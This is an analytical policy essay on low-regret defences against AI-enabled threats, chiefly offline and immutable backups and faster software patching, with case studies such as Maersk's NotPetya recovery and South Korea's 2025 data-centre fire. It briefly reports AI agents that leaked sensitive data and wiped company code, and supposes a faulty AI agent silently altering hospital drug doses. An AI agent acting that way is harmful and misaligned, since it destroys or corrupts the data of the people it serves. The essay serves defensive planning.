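The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their approach to AI policy on arguments of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it. But they don't want policy to depend on that prediction. They think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore argue that policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

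Narayanan and Kapoor describe three groups of resilience policies as "no regret". The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second builds the capacity to respond, for instance by hiring technical experts into government. The third consists of more direct measures, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to use AI. They do not count policies such as the open release of AI models as "no regret", because these would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

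This use of "no regret" is looser than the strict sense because it leaves out what the policies cost. The argument that people who disagree about AI can agree on these policies is stronger. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years and someone who thinks the idea is incoherent can both support better defences for hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that restricting access to dangerous biological materials works against terrorists whether or not they use AI.

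In a later essay for the institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions delay wider access only briefly. They suggest that restrictions still tempt governments because the executive can impose them on its own authority and AI companies bear most of the burden. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, in a system that offers many opportunities to block action. It spares the companies that burden, but hospitals, schools and taxpayers have to pay.

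None of this shows that restrictions are unnecessary. Bernardi and colleagues want both restrictions and defences, and even a few months' delay from restrictions is valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

### Objections and replies

A defence justified by present threats may be the wrong size for AI-enabled ones. Suppose a hospital generator with one day of fuel costs 10 points and saves 12 in ordinary storms. Fuel for another week costs 6 more and saves only 1 point in ordinary storms, but would save a further 50 in a long AI-enabled attack on the power grid. The generator and the first day's fuel are worth buying for storms alone. The extra week is worth buying only if the probability of such an attack exceeds (6 − 1)/50, or 10%, so that decision requires a forecast. Planners should therefore apply the break-even formula to each addition separately. "No-regret" describes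 a particular amount of a measure, and a government can't call unlimited spending on generators no-regret on the grounds that the first one is worth its cost.

Existing threats may also justify the wrong type of defence. A generator installed to cope with storms may not be protected against an intruder who tampers with its control software. In biology, a policy specialist at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, who blogs as oliviahelens, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders mostly lack factories and equipment. If so, a stockpile that is right for natural epidemics will be too small for deliberate ones. Planners can use existing threats to set a minimum level of defence, but they still have to check whether the same equipment would work against someone trying to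 defeat it.

Another objection is that the AI argument adds nothing. If a hospital was going to buy backups anyway, a campaign about AI risk can't be credited with the purchase. If the campaign brings the purchase forward by two years, its benefit is two years of protection. This is a fair way to judge a campaign, but many measures that seem worthwhile aren't in place, so a campaign could still make a difference. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome AI adding urgency to the repair of old weaknesses such as poor pandemic prevention, but they warn against relabelling those weaknesses as AI risks and then favouring remedies specific to AI. The opposite danger is that popular general defences crowd out measures that only AI risk could justify.

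Patt and colleagues are wary of counting uncertain future benefits at all. They examined climate vulnerability assessments, which combine forecasts of climate and of how well a society will be able to adapt. In 2004 researchers on a European project showed their maps to thirteen people from forestry, farming, tourism, government and other fields. The participants found the maps of physical impacts useful but couldn't see how the vulnerability maps would change their decisions. Patt and colleagues concluded that planners should judge no-regrets options "on their more certain payoffs". They feared that promises of lower vulnerability would draw money away from programmes with a proven record.

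In the formula, their advice amounts to relying on B0 and distrusting pB1. That is right for deciding whether to call a measure no-regret, since one that costs 10 and returns 8 today doesn't qualify, however large B1 may be. It is too strict as a rule for spending, because leaving out pB1 is equivalent to setting p to zero, which is a stronger forecast than 2%. A good appraisal would report C and B0 first and then p*, so that readers who distrust AI forecasts can see how much of the case depends on one.

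### When the AI threat is already present

The line between B0 and B1 moves as AI-enabled threats arrive. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) describes AI agents that have leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code, and expects such incidents to become a permanent risk for firms and governments. By late 2026, people were also using AI to find large numbers of software flaws, which attackers can exploit no matter who found them.

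Benefits against these threats now belong in B0. Suppose that 5 of the 100 points of B1 in the first example came from attacks already happening. B0 rises from 8 to 13 and B1 falls to 95, so a measure that needed a 2% chance of the AI threat is now justified without any forecast. Planners must move the 5 points from B1 to B0 so that they don't count them twice. They should also check C, because many newly discovered flaws mean more patches for staff to test and install. Future A changes as well, since "today's threats" now include some that AI created. Loss figures from before 2026 may therefore understate what a defence is worth, even if AI gets no more dangerous.

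## Offline and immutable backups

A backup is a copy of data that can replace the original. Many backups are on the same network as the original, so an intruder who takes over the network can delete both. Whether backups are a no-regret measure therefore depends on how an organisation builds them. The safest designs include an offline copy, which has no connection to any network, and an immutable copy, which not even administrators can change or delete for a set period.

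### How attackers destroy backups

Ransomware attackers first get into one computer. In a survey of 2,158 victims that the security company Sophos commissioned for *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), half of the attacks began with a malicious or phishing email, 23% with stolen logins and 18% with a software flaw. The attackers then look for an administrator's login, use it to reach other machines, and find out where the victim keeps its backups. They may also copy sensitive files to use for blackmail.

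Ransomware attackers disable the means of recovery before encrypting a victim's data. According to Elastio (2026), a company that sells ransomware checks for backups, attackers delete the snapshots that Windows keeps automatically, encrypt the machines that run the backup software, and take over backup administrators' accounts. With such an account, they can shorten how long the system keeps old copies, so that it deletes them itself.

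Attackers target backups because a victim who can restore the data has little reason to pay for the decryption key. Elastio's *The 2026 DBIR Makes Recovery Your Ransomware Plan* (2026) cites Sophos research in which 94% of victims reported an attempt on their backups and 57% of the attempts succeeded, so attackers compromised the backups of just over half of all victims. The median recovery cost for those victims was nearly $3 million, against about $375,000 for victims whose backups survived. Better backups probably explain only part of that gap, since firms that protect their backups well tend to have better overall security.

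AI is likely to have the most effect on the slow part of an attack, which is exploring the network and finding out which accounts control the backups. This work took skilled people days or weeks, whereas malicious software could already spread through a large company in minutes in 2017. If AI agents can do the exploring, a gang can attack many more victims at once, and less skilled criminals can join in. The AI company Anthropic (2026) also argues that AI is making it faster and cheaper to find software flaws and write the code to exploit them. As attacks speed up, defences that depend on staff noticing an intruder in time become less useful, but a backup disk in a locked cupboard remains as useful as before.

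### Copies that an intruder cannot reach

A sound design has at least two copies besides the working data, at least one of them in another building. The offline copy might be a set of tapes in a vault, which no login can reach. But somebody has to connect it, update it and disconnect it, so it is often weeks old.

Immutable backups stay connected, so the system can make a new one every hour or every night. The storage software blocks every command to alter or delete a backup until its lock expires. But the lock is itself software and may have flaws. Some products also let a privileged administrator lift it early, so their backups aren't truly immutable. An organisation that keeps both offline and immutable backups can still recover if it loses one kind.

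The backup system also needs its own logins, separate from those staff use elsewhere. Otherwise, an intruder who steals the main administrator's password also gains access to the backups. Relying on a single supplier is risky too. TechSpot's *Nine PBS lost access to 50TB of archives* (2026) reports that a broadcaster in St. Louis spent much of the year trying to recover its archives after its data centre vanished.

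A live duplicate of a system can take over if a machine breaks, but it can't replace a backup, because when someone deletes a file, the system also deletes it from the duplicate a moment later. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026), a South Korean plan for rebuilding the government's computing after a fire, requires agencies with standby systems to keep separate backups too.

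Planners describe what they want from recovery with two quantities. The recovery point is the moment to which the restored data go back. With a nightly backup, an organisation can lose up to a day's work. The recovery time is how long the service is down. A firm could have a copy from five minutes before the attack and still need a month to get it running. The Committee proposes targets for both, by class of system:

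| Class | Example | Recovery time | Recent data lost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Register of residents | Up to 1 hour | None | Two sites running at once |
| A2 | Epidemic control | 3–12 hours | Minutes | Standby servers |
| A3 | Budget accounts | 1–5 days | Minutes | Live copy of the data only |
| A4 | Agency websites | No target | No target | Off-site backup |

Short recovery times are expensive. The Committee's plan for 2026 includes 212 billion won for 13 systems that run at two sites at once, and 94 billion won for 121 systems where only the data is copied live. That is about 16 billion won per system for the first kind and 0.8 billion for the second, although the systems also differ in other ways.

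### How long a restore takes, and how long to keep copies

The size of the data and the speed of the connection set a minimum for the recovery time. If V is the volume in bytes, B the speed of the link in bits per second and e the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, the transfer takes

T = 8V / (eB) seconds.

Suppose a hospital must restore 500 terabytes of data over a link of 10 gigabits per second that runs at half efficiency. The transfer alone would take about nine days, and staff must also rebuild the servers and check the data for malicious software. Deciding the order of the restore beforehand costs almost nothing, and it would let the hospital transfer the 5 terabytes it needs most, such as current prescriptions and test results, in a little over two hours.

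The other condition is that at least one copy must date from before the break-in. If intruders were inside for longer than the organisation keeps its copies, no such copy exists. In Nevada, a state employee downloaded malicious software as early as May 2025, but the state did not discover the attack until August, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*. An organisation in that position that kept copies for only 30 days would have no clean copy. It might still save its documents by reinstalling all the software from a trusted source and restoring only the data, but this takes longer and staff can't be sure what the intruders changed. Keeping a few monthly copies offline for a year is a cheap precaution.

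Organisations can find out whether these measures work only by testing them. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state company, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning and has its staff switch to the recovery centre. Its managers told the Committee that such drills interrupt services, so they happen only if the head of the organisation insists.

### What the surveys and reviews show

Recent figures on recovery come mostly from companies that sell protection. In Sophos's survey, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks. Of those victims, 66% used backups to recover and 48% paid the ransom and got data back, with some doing both. Excluding any ransom, the median recovery cost was $375,000, but a few very large bills raised the average to $1.7 million. About 55% of victims recovered within a week and 83% within a month.

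Other surveys are less encouraging. ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery* (2026) reports a study by Veeam, which sells backup software. Nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly, but only 28% fully restored their data. A survey of 700 IT managers by Object First, which sells immutable storage, found that only 16% had immutable backups, according to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware* (2026). The share of victims who recovered at least three quarters of their data fell from 57% to 39%.

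Sophos, by contrast, found that the use of backups for recovery rose from 54% to 66% in a year. Both trends could be real, since a victim that restores only half its files has still used its backups. All three companies benefit if their readers worry about ransomware, and they define recovery differently, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. Still, it seems safe to conclude that most victims get some data back and that many don't get all of it.

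Official reviews cover fewer cases but are less likely to be shaped by commercial interests. Nevada's own review put the cost of recovery at at least $1.5 million, which insurance covered. The state took nearly a month to fully restore its services. Meanwhile, residents couldn't get driving licences and employers couldn't check the backgrounds of new staff.

### Maersk and NotPetya, 2017

The best-known case of a failed backup plan is Maersk, the Danish shipping company. In June 2017 it was hit by NotPetya, malware that struck Ukraine first and then spread around the world. NotPetya resembled ransomware, but Fortune (2018) notes that it essentially destroyed the data, so paying the ransom would not recover it. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

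NotPetya entered Maersk's network through a server that ran MeDoc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of technology, told Computer Weekly that an administrator with control of the whole network had logged on to that server the day before. NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials from the server's memory and used them to infect 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

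Maersk staff found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, according to Andy Greenberg's account in WIRED, quoted by TimeMachineGo (2018). They found no backups of the domain controllers, the servers that hold the map of the network and decide who may use what. Maersk had about 150 of these around the world, and each copied its data to the others so that any one could replace the rest (Bekker, 2018). Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Without a domain controller, the other backups were of little use. The index showing where each backup was stored was also on an infected server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

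One domain controller survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. It held several hundred gigabytes, and the office's connection was so slow that sending them to England would have taken days. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes what Maersk did instead. Nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London. (Banks remembers the power cut as having been in Lagos.)

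Maersk could not begin reissuing computers to most of its staff for two weeks, and it put its losses at $250 million to $300 million, according to Quest, a software vendor. Semperis (2021) quotes Andy Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, as saying that nine days was too long to recover the login system and recommending a target of 24 hours. Maersk survived because it happened to have an offline copy, though a deliberate one would have fitted on a single disk.

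### The South Korean data-centre fire, 2025

On 26 September 2025, workers at a government data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to protect the servers from a battery fire when one of the batteries caught fire. According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), state auditors later found that the contractors had subcontracted the job to unregistered firms, which had not fully cut the power.

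The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the shutdown stopped all 709 at the centre. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that the affected services included post offices, mobile identity cards and the booking system for cremations. Officials went back to paper and fax. Only 28 of the 647 systems on an early government list had standby servers, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

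The worst loss was the G-Drive, where civil servants stored their working documents. It held 858 terabytes for about 125,000 active users, and the government had never backed it up. In Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*, a ministry official said this was because the drive, unlike the other systems, was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". Final reports survived in a separate document system, but drafts and notes did not, and the personnel ministry had kept all its work on the G-Drive. The excuse is weak, because a first copy over the hospital's link from the earlier example would take about 16 days, and later backups would need to copy only the changes. The whole drive would also fit on about fifty tape cartridges of the kind sold that year.

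Full recovery took 95 days. Staff told the Committee that restoring backups by hand and buying new machines took much of that time. The auditors found that the centre had set no target recovery times for each class of system, so it started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important services. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. One agency had asked for a standby system in March 2024, but the centre had told it to wait until the policy was settled.

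The centre estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. The auditors included costs to society and put it at 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). No attacker was involved, so all of this is a present-day loss that better preparation could have reduced.

Backing up the G-Drive is much easier to justify than keeping a live duplicate of every system. The 134 standby and copying systems planned for 2026 cost 306 billion won. Suppose a fire like this happens once in 20 years, and the equipment lasts ten years and would prevent the entire loss. The equipment would then save about 176 billion won on average, so protection against smaller outages or deliberate attacks would have to be worth the other 130 billion or so.

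### What backups cannot restore

Backups don't protect against data theft. In Sophos's survey, 16% of attacks involved both encryption and theft, and another 2% were extortion without encryption. A victim that can restore all its data may still face a threat to publish its patients' records. Each backup is also another copy to steal, so organisations should encrypt their backups and store the keys separately.

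Silently altered data are harder to restore. If an intruder or a faulty AI agent changes a few drug doses in a hospital's records each day, the backup system copies the errors. When someone notices a month later, the recent copies are wrong and the older ones lack a month of genuine entries. Staff then have to compare versions and use the access logs to work out who changed what.

Backups may not include the logs of who viewed each record. *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026) describes an accident at Nottingham University Hospitals in August 2026. Staff ran prepared instructions but left one setting unchanged, and overwrote maternity records covering 2011 to 2022. The hospital trust restored the clinical information but not the full history of who had viewed it, so in most cases it may never be able to confirm whether a particular person looked at a particular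 record.

Restoring data also requires working machines. Computing equipment accounted for 130.3 billion of the first 152.1 billion won that South Korea released for emergency recovery. Maersk had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers.

Recovery may also take much longer if many victims need help at once. Suppose an attack hits 200 hospitals in a country with 20 specialist recovery teams, and each hospital occupies a team for two weeks. The last hospitals would recover after 20 weeks, even with perfect backups. South Korea faced a smaller version of this problem after the fire at a single site, when it called in every specialist server-cleaning company it could find nationwide. AI could make such queues more common by letting attackers hit many organisations at once. Backups that an organisation's own staff can restore would then be more useful than backups that need a consultant.

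### Upkeep, deletion and spare hardware

Backups need regular work. The amount of data grows, staff add new systems and forget to back them up, and old tapes need drives that can still read them. Restore tests take staff time and sometimes interrupt services. This work and disruption are easy to leave out of cost estimates because they never appear on the supplier's invoice.

Immutable backups can conflict with privacy law. Under the European Union's data protection rules, for example, people can in many cases require an organisation to erase their data, but one person's data cannot be erased from an immutable backup before its lock expires. One solution is to keep a short list of erased records and delete them again after any restore. Another is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and destroy the key on request, although this makes the system more complex, and losing the keys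 by accident would make the backup unreadable. Keeping backups longer protects against intruders who stay hidden for months but delays erasure, so an organisation needs a fixed retention period that it can justify.

For power grids and water systems, a reserve of spare control hardware serves the same purpose as a backup. An attacker who corrupts a device's built-in software can make it permanently unusable, and a replacement may take a long time to arrive. Anthropic proposes that the US government build a strategic reserve of three kinds of device: protective relays, which cut off a power line when a fault occurs; remote terminal units, which pass readings and commands between a control room and distant equipment; and programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves.

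Spares also help after floods and lightning, so a modest stock may pay for itself today. A reserve large enough for a national attack probably wouldn't, so it is low-regret at most. The spares must match the devices in use, and operators need offline copies of each site's settings. If the spares have the same flaw as the originals, an attacker can disable them as soon as operators install them.

### The four questions

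In future A, where AI adds little to today's threats, offline and immutable copies almost certainly still pay for themselves at most organisations with valuable data. Suppose they cost a firm $40,000 a year and good backups explain the whole $2.6 million gap between the median recovery bills. The copies then pay for themselves if the yearly chance of an attack that would destroy ordinary backups is above about 1.5%, or about 3% if good backups explain only half the gap. The threshold is lower once fires and staff mistakes are counted, because the copies protect against those too. A small firm that could re-enter its data in a week may need only the offline disk. In future C, where AI accidents are frequent, the copies are worth more, because an AI agent with an administrator's login can delete everything except what is offline or locked.

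However AI-enabled threats develop, the main dangers of keeping offline and immutable backups are theft of the extra copies and false confidence in backups that nobody has tested. Encryption and restore drills reduce these dangers at moderate cost.

The organisation pays for offline and immutable backups, but much of the benefit goes to others. The Korean centre's own estimate of its losses was only about a sixth of the auditors' total, which supports setting a legal minimum standard for essential services.

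Planners can reverse this measure by ending storage rentals or selling the equipment, but they can't shorten the lock on an immutable copy once they have set it. An organisation that is unsure how long to keep these copies should therefore start with a short lock and lengthen it later.

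## Faster software patching

Unlike backups, which limit the damage after a break-in, patches can prevent one. A patch is an update that corrects a flaw in a program, and attackers got in through such flaws in 18% of the ransomware attacks in Sophos's survey. Updates sometimes break the machines they should protect, so fast patching is not a no-regret measure for every machine, and the best speed differs from one to another.

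### From discovery to installation

Patching starts when somebody discovers a flaw. An honest finder reports it privately to whoever maintains the software. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the maintainers are often volunteers. The maintainers write a fix and release it, usually with an entry in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known flaws. Each organisation that uses the software then tests the patch on its own systems and installs it.

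AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than any other stage of patching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as an example of how a team with AI tools can find and resolve hundreds of issues in one release cycle. Attackers can use similar tools and exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must complete all the remaining stages before their systems are protected.

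Releasing a fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the patch. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's researchers see hackers getting better at this with AI, and that hackers may find it easier than discovering new flaws. Some projects make this even easier by fixing a flaw in their public development code but not in the released versions that people use. Bressers (2026) says in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find.

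Testing and installation still depend mostly on people. A hospital, for example, has to check that a patched system still works with its laboratory equipment, then find a time to restart it. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the ratings firm Moody's. Attackers are often quicker. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German technology site, cites an estimate by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on flaws, that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that when working attack code was available, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of the code's publication.

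### How many flaws, and how many attacks

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026, about 1.4% of the total, and KIberblick reports that this share has stayed stable.

Microsoft's monthly updates show the same growth. In October 2026 it fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any full year before 2026 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). Microsoft credits AI language models for the volume. Attackers were already exploiting just one of these flaws.

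A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the year's growth in recorded flaws to AI, but APNIC points to other causes too, such as organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished flaws and researchers examining open-source projects that nobody had looked at closely before. A doubling in recorded flaws therefore doesn't mean that the danger has doubled.

The 1.4% figure is also rough. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number exploited. Attackers will also exploit some recent flaws later. Google's narrower count includes 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace the yearly total would rise by about two thirds, so attacks seem to be increasing,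 though more slowly than the number of recorded flaws.

### Project Glasswing and the overloaded maintainers

The best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The project gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger.

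By 2 November, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The count comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result "a staggering failure". The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes beside the ledger shows more fixes, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. It adds that neither the 217 nor the 629 covers what companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

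Even on the more favorable count, only 12% of the reported flaws have a fix. In May the dashboard showed that 97 of 1,596 flaws had been patched, according to Openwall (2026), a project that hosts security mailing lists. Between then and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. Some delay is normal because patches take time to write, but the backlog roughly tripled over that period.

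A backlog of secret flaws is dangerous because other people can find them too. VulnCheck notes that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. If honest researchers are finding the same flaws, attackers probably are as well.

Many reports also waste the maintainers' time. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total, and the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without the same independent check. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor flaws only in public, where more people can help with them but attackers can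 also read them.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). KIberblick runs its own, much smaller search and verifies every finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it has reported.

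### Choosing what to patch first

If attackers exploit only 14 flaws in every 1,000, a team that patches in arbitrary order will spend nearly all its time on flaws that nobody attacks. Severity scores don't solve this, because they measure how much damage an attack could do, not whether anyone is attempting it. Microsoft rated 113 of the 974 flaws it fixed in September as critical, but attackers were exploiting only two of the 974 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 1,000 Security Holes*).

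A directive that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued to federal agencies in June 2026 is a better guide. For each flaw, agency staff check whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or full control. In the worst case, the agency must patch within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds the effect on the business to these criteria, because the same flaw does more harm on a payroll server than on a lobby display.

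The other 986 flaws still need patches eventually, because nobody knows in advance which 14 flaws attackers will choose. Attackers may choose so few partly because they lack skilled people, a shortage AI could relieve. Old flaws also remain useful to them. In the first week of September 2026, Zero Day Clock showed attackers still trying a flaw published in 2017.

Software makers combine many fixes in one update, so fixing 1,400 flaws takes fewer than 1,400 separate jobs. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* advises system owners to budget for the number of different products they run, which affects their workload more than the number of flaws does. Removing unused software is therefore one of the cheapest ways to patch faster.

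### Wait or install at once

Let h be the chance per day that attackers exploit a flaw on a particular machine, and L the loss if they do. Waiting d days then costs about

h·d·L.

Let q be the chance that the patch is bad, and F the cost of the outage it would cause. Installing at once costs

q·F.

If other users would find any fault in the patch during the wait, it is worth waiting for up to qF/(hL) days. The figures below are invented. Attackers are already exploiting the server's flaw. The controller runs the pumps at a water plant and has no connection to the internet.

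| | Internet-facing server | Water-plant controller |
|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of exploitation (h) | 0.5% | 0.0002% |
| Loss from an attack (L) | $2 million | $5 million |
| Cost of each day's wait | $10,000 | $10 |
| Chance of a bad patch (q) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Cost of an outage (F) | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of installing at once | $200 | $6,000 |
| Longest worthwhile wait | About 30 minutes | 600 days |

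The server's owner should install the patch immediately. The plant's engineers should wait for their next planned shutdown, even though an attack on the plant would be more expensive. If the shutdown is 90 days away, waiting adds $900 in expected cost. But a bad patch would do less harm while the pumps are off. If it cost $20,000 instead of $300,000, the total expected cost of waiting would be $1,300, compared with $6,000 for installing at once.

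Isolating the controller matters more than patching it. If someone connected it to the internet and h rose to 0.1%, each day of waiting would cost $5,000 and the engineers would have little more than a day. They should disconnect the controller before deciding about the patch.

Most flaws on the server are less urgent than the one in the table. Suppose there is a 1.4% chance that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere within a year, and that if they do, they will reach one in a hundred of the organisations that have it. The expected loss is then $280 a year, or about $5 a week. A week of testing that catches half of all bad patches saves $100, so it is well worth the delay.

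The main difficulty in using the formula is that h changes. It may be tiny for months and then jump when somebody publishes attack code, so staff need to review their decision to wait. They also need to check that the code is real. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the most common reason VulnCheck's researchers reject supposed attack code on GitHub is that it contains no attack code. AI is likely to raise h by helping attackers turn patches into attacks. It could lower q by helping to test patches, or raise it if software makers rush their fixes.

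### When the update does the damage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software, which runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected computers kept crashing at startup, so staff had to repair them by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

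CrowdStrike's update was a file of rules for detecting attacks, not strictly a patch. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of the program still received new rules at once, which made the update harder to avoid. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have been affected.

The US director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The outage was one of several between 11 and 17 November. Others hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase and Apple, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused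 them. The NSA outage is the clearest case so far of the AI-driven increase in patches causing harm, though the attribution rests on one official's account.

Attackers can also put their own code in an update. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a back door in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The updates carried the company's genuine digital signature. The back door did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, and no one exposed it until December, about nine months after the first malicious update, so waiting a week to install the updates would have protected hardly anyone. The best protection against a malicious update is to limit what each program can reach, so that a network-management tool, for example, can't open connections to unknown servers.

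### Equipment that nobody can patch

Some machines will never get another patch. The maker may have closed or stopped supporting the product, and a pump controller or hospital scanner can keep working for decades after support for its software ends. Support dates can also change. Microsoft planned to end Windows 10 updates in October 2025 but has extended them twice, now to October 2027.

The usual remedy is to take the machine off the internet and allow it to exchange only the few kinds of message it needs. A stricter method is a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. The control room can then read a pump's pressure, but nobody can send the pump a command from outside. Isolation means that a technician must drive to the plant to change a setting, and it fails if somebody connects a modem to avoid the trip.

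Anthropic proposes that governments require makers to publish end-of-support dates. Governments would also pay operators to list and isolate machines that can't receive updates, and would fund replacements, starting with the most exposed and important machines. Listing the machines is probably the best first step, because it is cheap and operators can't isolate machines they don't know about.

### Staged rollouts, AI-written fixes and safer languages

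If every organisation waits for others to try a patch first, nobody discovers its faults. In a staged rollout, the software maker instead sends the update to a small random sample of machines, checks that they still work, and then sends it to larger groups. This spreads the risk of going first across all users. The last group stays exposed to the original flaw for longer, so if attackers are already exploiting it, the stages should take hours rather than weeks.

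AI can help maintainers more by writing fixes than by reporting more flaws. Anthropic wants public money to fund tools that write patches, adapt them to older versions of the software and test them. A maintainer still has to read each fix, because a fix that passes every test may still leave part of the flaw in place or add a new flaw. Projects may also come to depend on a few AI companies for this work.

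A more ambitious remedy is to remove the cause of many flaws by writing software in memory-safe languages such as Rust. In older languages such as C, programmers must keep track of which parts of memory a program may use. A mistake may let an attacker write data outside the permitted area and take control of the program. Catanzaro, who works on the GNOME desktop for Linux, argues in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026) that writing secure code in such languages is too hard even for experienced developers. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

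Under a proposal called the Great Refactor, AI would translate hundreds of millions of lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues expect this to eliminate whole classes of flaws and save billions of dollars. About two thirds of the roughly 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors of the kind Rust is designed to prevent. The rest include faulty login checks and weak encryption, which a translation into Rust would preserve.

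Translation could also introduce new faults, and a volunteer who knows only C can't maintain a program in Rust. It makes sense to start with small, widely used components that read files from untrusted sources, such as image decoders, and to check whether the translated versions need fewer patches.

### A national patching effort and binding deadlines

Fist and colleagues also recommend Operation Patchlight, a three-year national programme that would use advanced AI to find and patch flaws in open-source code before attackers exploit them. It would give defenders of critical infrastructure AI tools and free computing power. There is a good case for acting quickly. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and openly available models are only about eight months behind the best American ones, so many attackers may soon be able to find flaws that few people can find today.

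But finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck. If Patchlight doubled the 21 reports a day in Anthropic's figures without also increasing the three fixes, it would mostly lengthen the queue. The same applies to Anthropic's proposal that the national cybersecurity agency be able to handle 10 to 100 times today's volume of disclosures, each in less than seven days. Both programmes should pay people, including maintainers, to check reports and review fixes. Their managers should measure success by the number of machines patched, because a fix only protects users who have installed it.

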